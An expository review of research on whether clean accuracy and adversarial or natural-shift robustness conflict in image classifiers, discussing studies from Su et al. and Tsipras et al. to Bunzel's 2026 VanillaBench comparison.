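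"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports tests of 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or PGD attacks, and others used unaltered pictures from new sources. Clean accuracy was a very good predictor of accuracy on four sets of new pictures. Among ordinary networks, it explained essentially all of the variation on ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection process, and 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. It explained 95% and 83% on the other two sets, which consist of video frames.

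After adjusting for clean accuracy, robustness to synthetic changes predicted performance on new pictures much less well. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Only extra training data helped on several kinds of new pictures, and not every network trained with it benefited.

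Neighbouring video frames differ by small, natural perturbations. Taori and colleagues counted a network as correct on a labelled frame only if it also correctly classified every frame up to ten places before and after it. On two video sets, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate by this measure than predicted from their clean accuracy. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s. Their accuracy fell less between the labelled frame and the worst nearby frame, but it started lower.

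### Worst-case distance in 18 ImageNet networks

The best-known evidence that accurate networks are fragile comes from Su, Zhang and colleagues' *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). They attacked 18 published ImageNet networks, with clean accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%, on up to 1,000 pictures each. A binary search found attack settings that kept the change to each picture small. The attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, so the distances are longer than the distance to the nearest wrong class, but the comparison between networks is still informative.

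They fitted a line to six of the networks:

ℓ∞ distance = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062.

The formula gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, which is 56.9% accurate, and 0.011 for NASNet, which is 82.7% accurate. Halving the error rate reduces the distance by about 0.02.

The downward slope in this result follows from how the six networks were chosen. They form the Pareto frontier, which means that no other network in the sample beats any of them on both accuracy and distance. The more accurate of any two networks on the frontier must have the shorter distance, because otherwise it would beat the other on both. The frontier would therefore slope downwards even if accuracy and distance were unrelated, so only its logarithmic shape is a finding.

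The formula also can't hold for much more accurate networks. It gives a distance of zero at 88.2% accuracy, which the best ImageNet networks have since passed, and negative distances above that.

The other networks don't follow the pattern. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was one of the most vulnerable in the sample, although AlexNet, the most robust, was about as accurate. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper versions were more accurate and also slightly more robust in the ℓ∞ norm. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. Batch normalisation may be one relevant difference between architectures. AlexNet and the original VGG networks lack it, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments it reduced resistance to most stronger perturbations.

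They found a similar trend when they used only the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly, so the trend is not just an artefact of accurate networks classifying more of the difficult pictures correctly. Those pictures may lie close to a network's boundary, which would lower its average distance.

### Correlations in larger collections

In a larger and newer set of 326 ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues found a positive rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness to attack, rather than a negative one. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so the built-in link between the two accuracies cannot explain the result. The correlation was statistically significant, and the conclusion held when they used AutoAttack.

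How much the networks differed depended heavily on the attack. Their scores averaged 0.20 (standard deviation 0.11) under the fast gradient sign method and PGD combined. Under AutoAttack, they averaged 0.04 (standard deviation 0.03), because almost every network without adversarial training failed completely. The two measures ranked the networks similarly but not identically, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

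Networks trained with Wightman and colleagues' A1 recipe scored 0.47 under the combined gradient attacks, compared with 0.12 for the same architectures with their usual training. Under AutoAttack, the scores were 0.05 and 0.03. Most images that survived the weaker attacks therefore had misclassified versions nearby that those attacks missed. A1 could still give a real gain at much smaller perturbation sizes, such as the 0.5/255 that Gavrikov and Keuper used.

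Hesse and colleagues report that the A1 networks kept only 6% of their clean accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 50% for the ordinary ones. But Gavrikov and Keuper measured 50.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C for an A1 ResNet-50. A difference in how the two groups prepared the pictures seems more likely than a real collapse. Networks with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes make up about a sixth of the collection, so if the 6% figure is wrong, it could distort the collection's correlations with corruption robustness.

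The correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions also depends on which networks are sampled. It was 0.65 in a smaller set chosen to resemble the networks in an earlier study, but there was no detectable correlation across all 326 networks. The correlation was negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers, so pooling the two hid both trends.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all tested on the same 1,000 pictures. Two of them have 75.3% clean accuracy, but under AutoAttack at 4/255 one is 38.8% accurate and the other 47.0%. A third has 75.0% clean accuracy and is 53.6% accurate under the same attack. Clean accuracy is therefore nearly identical across the three networks, while accuracy under this attack differs by almost 15 points.

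Across eleven networks from the list, with clean accuracies from 69.6% to 79.1%, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.55. Removing the two least accurate networks and the most accurate one leaves eight with clean accuracies between 73.4% and 75.8%, and the correlation drops to −0.23. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero with so few networks, but the change shows how strongly a correlation can depend on a few networks at the ends of the range.

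### When less sensitive networks generalise better

The strongest evidence that accuracy and robustness are related comes from *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). Roman Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying the optimiser, network size and other hyperparameters. They measured how steeply each network's class probabilities changed with the input. Networks with less sensitive outputs tended to generalise better, meaning that their accuracy fell less between training and test images.

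Networks trained on random labels or with the whole training set in each batch were more sensitive and generalised worse, while those trained with data augmentation were less sensitive and generalised better. Because the networks covered a broad range of training choices, these results are more relevant to hyperparameters than a comparison of published architectures would be.

It is still compatible with accuracy failing to rank the best networks, partly because a correlation weakens when the range narrows. Let r be the correlation between accuracy and robustness in a wide collection, and let u be the spread of accuracies in a narrower group as a fraction of the original spread. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

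r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

Suppose the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is 0.8 in a collection of networks whose accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points. Among networks with a standard deviation of one point, the correlation falls to 0.13. The relation is the same in both groups, but it is harder to see against the scatter when accuracies vary less. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s, which differed only in their random seed, are an extreme case of a narrow range.

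Higher confidence alone can lower a classifier's sensitivity without moving the decision boundary farther from the input, so sensitivity doesn't measure boundary distance. With two classes, the slope of the predicted class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score margin, and p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1.

Part of the correlation may come from how sensitivity is measured. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary, so a network with low confidence on many test pictures will have a high average sensitivity, and it is also likely to make more mistakes. Novak and colleagues' result is good evidence that smooth outputs correlate with generalisation across very different training settings, but it doesn't show that the more accurate of two good networks has a boundary farther from its inputs.

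### Larger networks and larger training sets

Accuracy and robustness can also rise together because a third factor improves both. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, altered objects, or used corruptions and artistic renderings, but didn't search for the most damaging change. For each model, they measured the share of correctly classified images that became misclassified under attack.

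A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in this share, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of tenfold data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of tenfold size was still 12.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of more data was therefore due to model size.

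The fit describes these 36 models and doesn't show that size itself caused the gain, since architecture and data quality varied too. The best model, the largest DINO v2, had a misclassification share of 10.3%. It was trained on 142 million selected images, and two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. The paper doesn't report a correlation between clean accuracy and resistance. However, increasing model size often raises clean accuracy too, so size could produce such a correlation even if accuracy and resistance don't affect each other.

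### A dataset in which accuracy and robustness must conflict

In a strict trade-off, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a dataset where this is provably true. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

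With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of this average gives the right label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature against the true label and move its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then points to the wrong class, and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The first feature remains as accurate as before, because moving from +1 to 0.94 doesn't change its sign.

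No cleverer classifier can escape. After the attack, a positive example whose first feature is correct looks just like an unaltered negative example whose first feature is wrong. To withstand the attack, the classifier has to call such inputs positive, which means misclassifying the unaltered negatives. At p = 95%, the attacked positives make up 95% of their class and the unaltered negatives only 5% of theirs, a ratio of 19 to 1. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

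δp / (1 − p).

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can't exceed 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The theorem concerns an artificial dataset, but Tsipras and colleagues reported a matching pattern in image classifiers. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were few, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. One would expect this if weak features become more useful to a standard classifier as it sees more data, though other explanations are possible.

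### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (not the group behind boundary thickness), replied that real image classes are well separated. For four datasets, they found the closest pair of pictures with different labels and measured the ℓ∞ distance between them:

| Dataset | Closest pair, test and training | Closest pair, both in training set | Usual perturbation size |
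|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the usual perturbation size, so an attacker can't make two images of different classes identical, even by perturbing both.

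They then proved that if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand every change smaller than r. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so it is classified correctly. Moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays the same.

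The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier built from a finite training set has only some of them, so it can misclassify new pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while they measured only samples. They argue that very similar pictures from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

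A well-separated sample doesn't show that a classifier can learn to be both accurate and robust on new pictures. In a sample of 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' dataset with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels will typically be more than 4 apart, because any two examples differ considerably in at least one of those noisy features. That distance is about 70 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair with different labels is only about seven times the usual perturbation size apart. The artificial sample therefore looks much better separated than CIFAR-10, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict on new examples from the same distribution.

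The separation measurements rule out a simpler argument for a trade-off, that images of different classes in these datasets overlap at the usual perturbation sizes. They do not show whether the features that generalise best are also fragile, as they are in the artificial dataset, where this causes the conflict.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the trade-off in existing training methods. Adversarial training, TRADES and a related method that uses extra unlabelled images produced the smoothest and most robust networks, but these networks did much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout to TRADES and the method with extra images narrowed this gap and improved both clean and robust test accuracy, so those networks had not yet reached any unavoidable limit.

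### The accuracy cost of today's robust networks

Whatever its cause, the practical cost is large. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from the RobustBench ranking with published results for networks without adversarial training. One comparison used the same or a closely related architecture, and another used the most accurate network on record:

| Dataset and perturbation size | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to similar architecture | Gap to best network |
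|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |

The gap to a similar architecture is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since the best networks also differ in size, design and training data. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the networks. When he kept only exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while the other gaps changed by about half a point or less.

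Differences in training recipes can also make adversarial training appear to reduce clean accuracy less than it does. About a quarter of the robust networks in the larger CIFAR-10 group used extra training data, which tends to raise clean accuracy. For ResNet-50, the gap is measured against PyTorch's v1 weights and would be almost five points wider against v2. A controlled estimate would require training each network with and without adversarial training, using the same data and an otherwise identical recipe.

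The gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and those trained without adversarial training has narrowed, which suggests that much of the early loss of accuracy came from the methods of the time. On ImageNet, robust networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. Over the same years, the best network without adversarial training went from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the difference shrank from about 25 points to 14. Newer architectures probably account for part of the improvement.

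Among the robust networks, those with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust. The ten most robust networks in the larger CIFAR-10 group have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for the whole group. The figures are 77.9% and 73.1% on ImageNet, and 74.9% and 66.6% on CIFAR-100. More data and larger networks can improve both accuracy and robustness, while switching from standard to adversarial training raises robustness and usually lowers clean accuracy. In a study that mixes the two kinds of network, the correlation can therefore be positive or negative, depending on how many of each are included.
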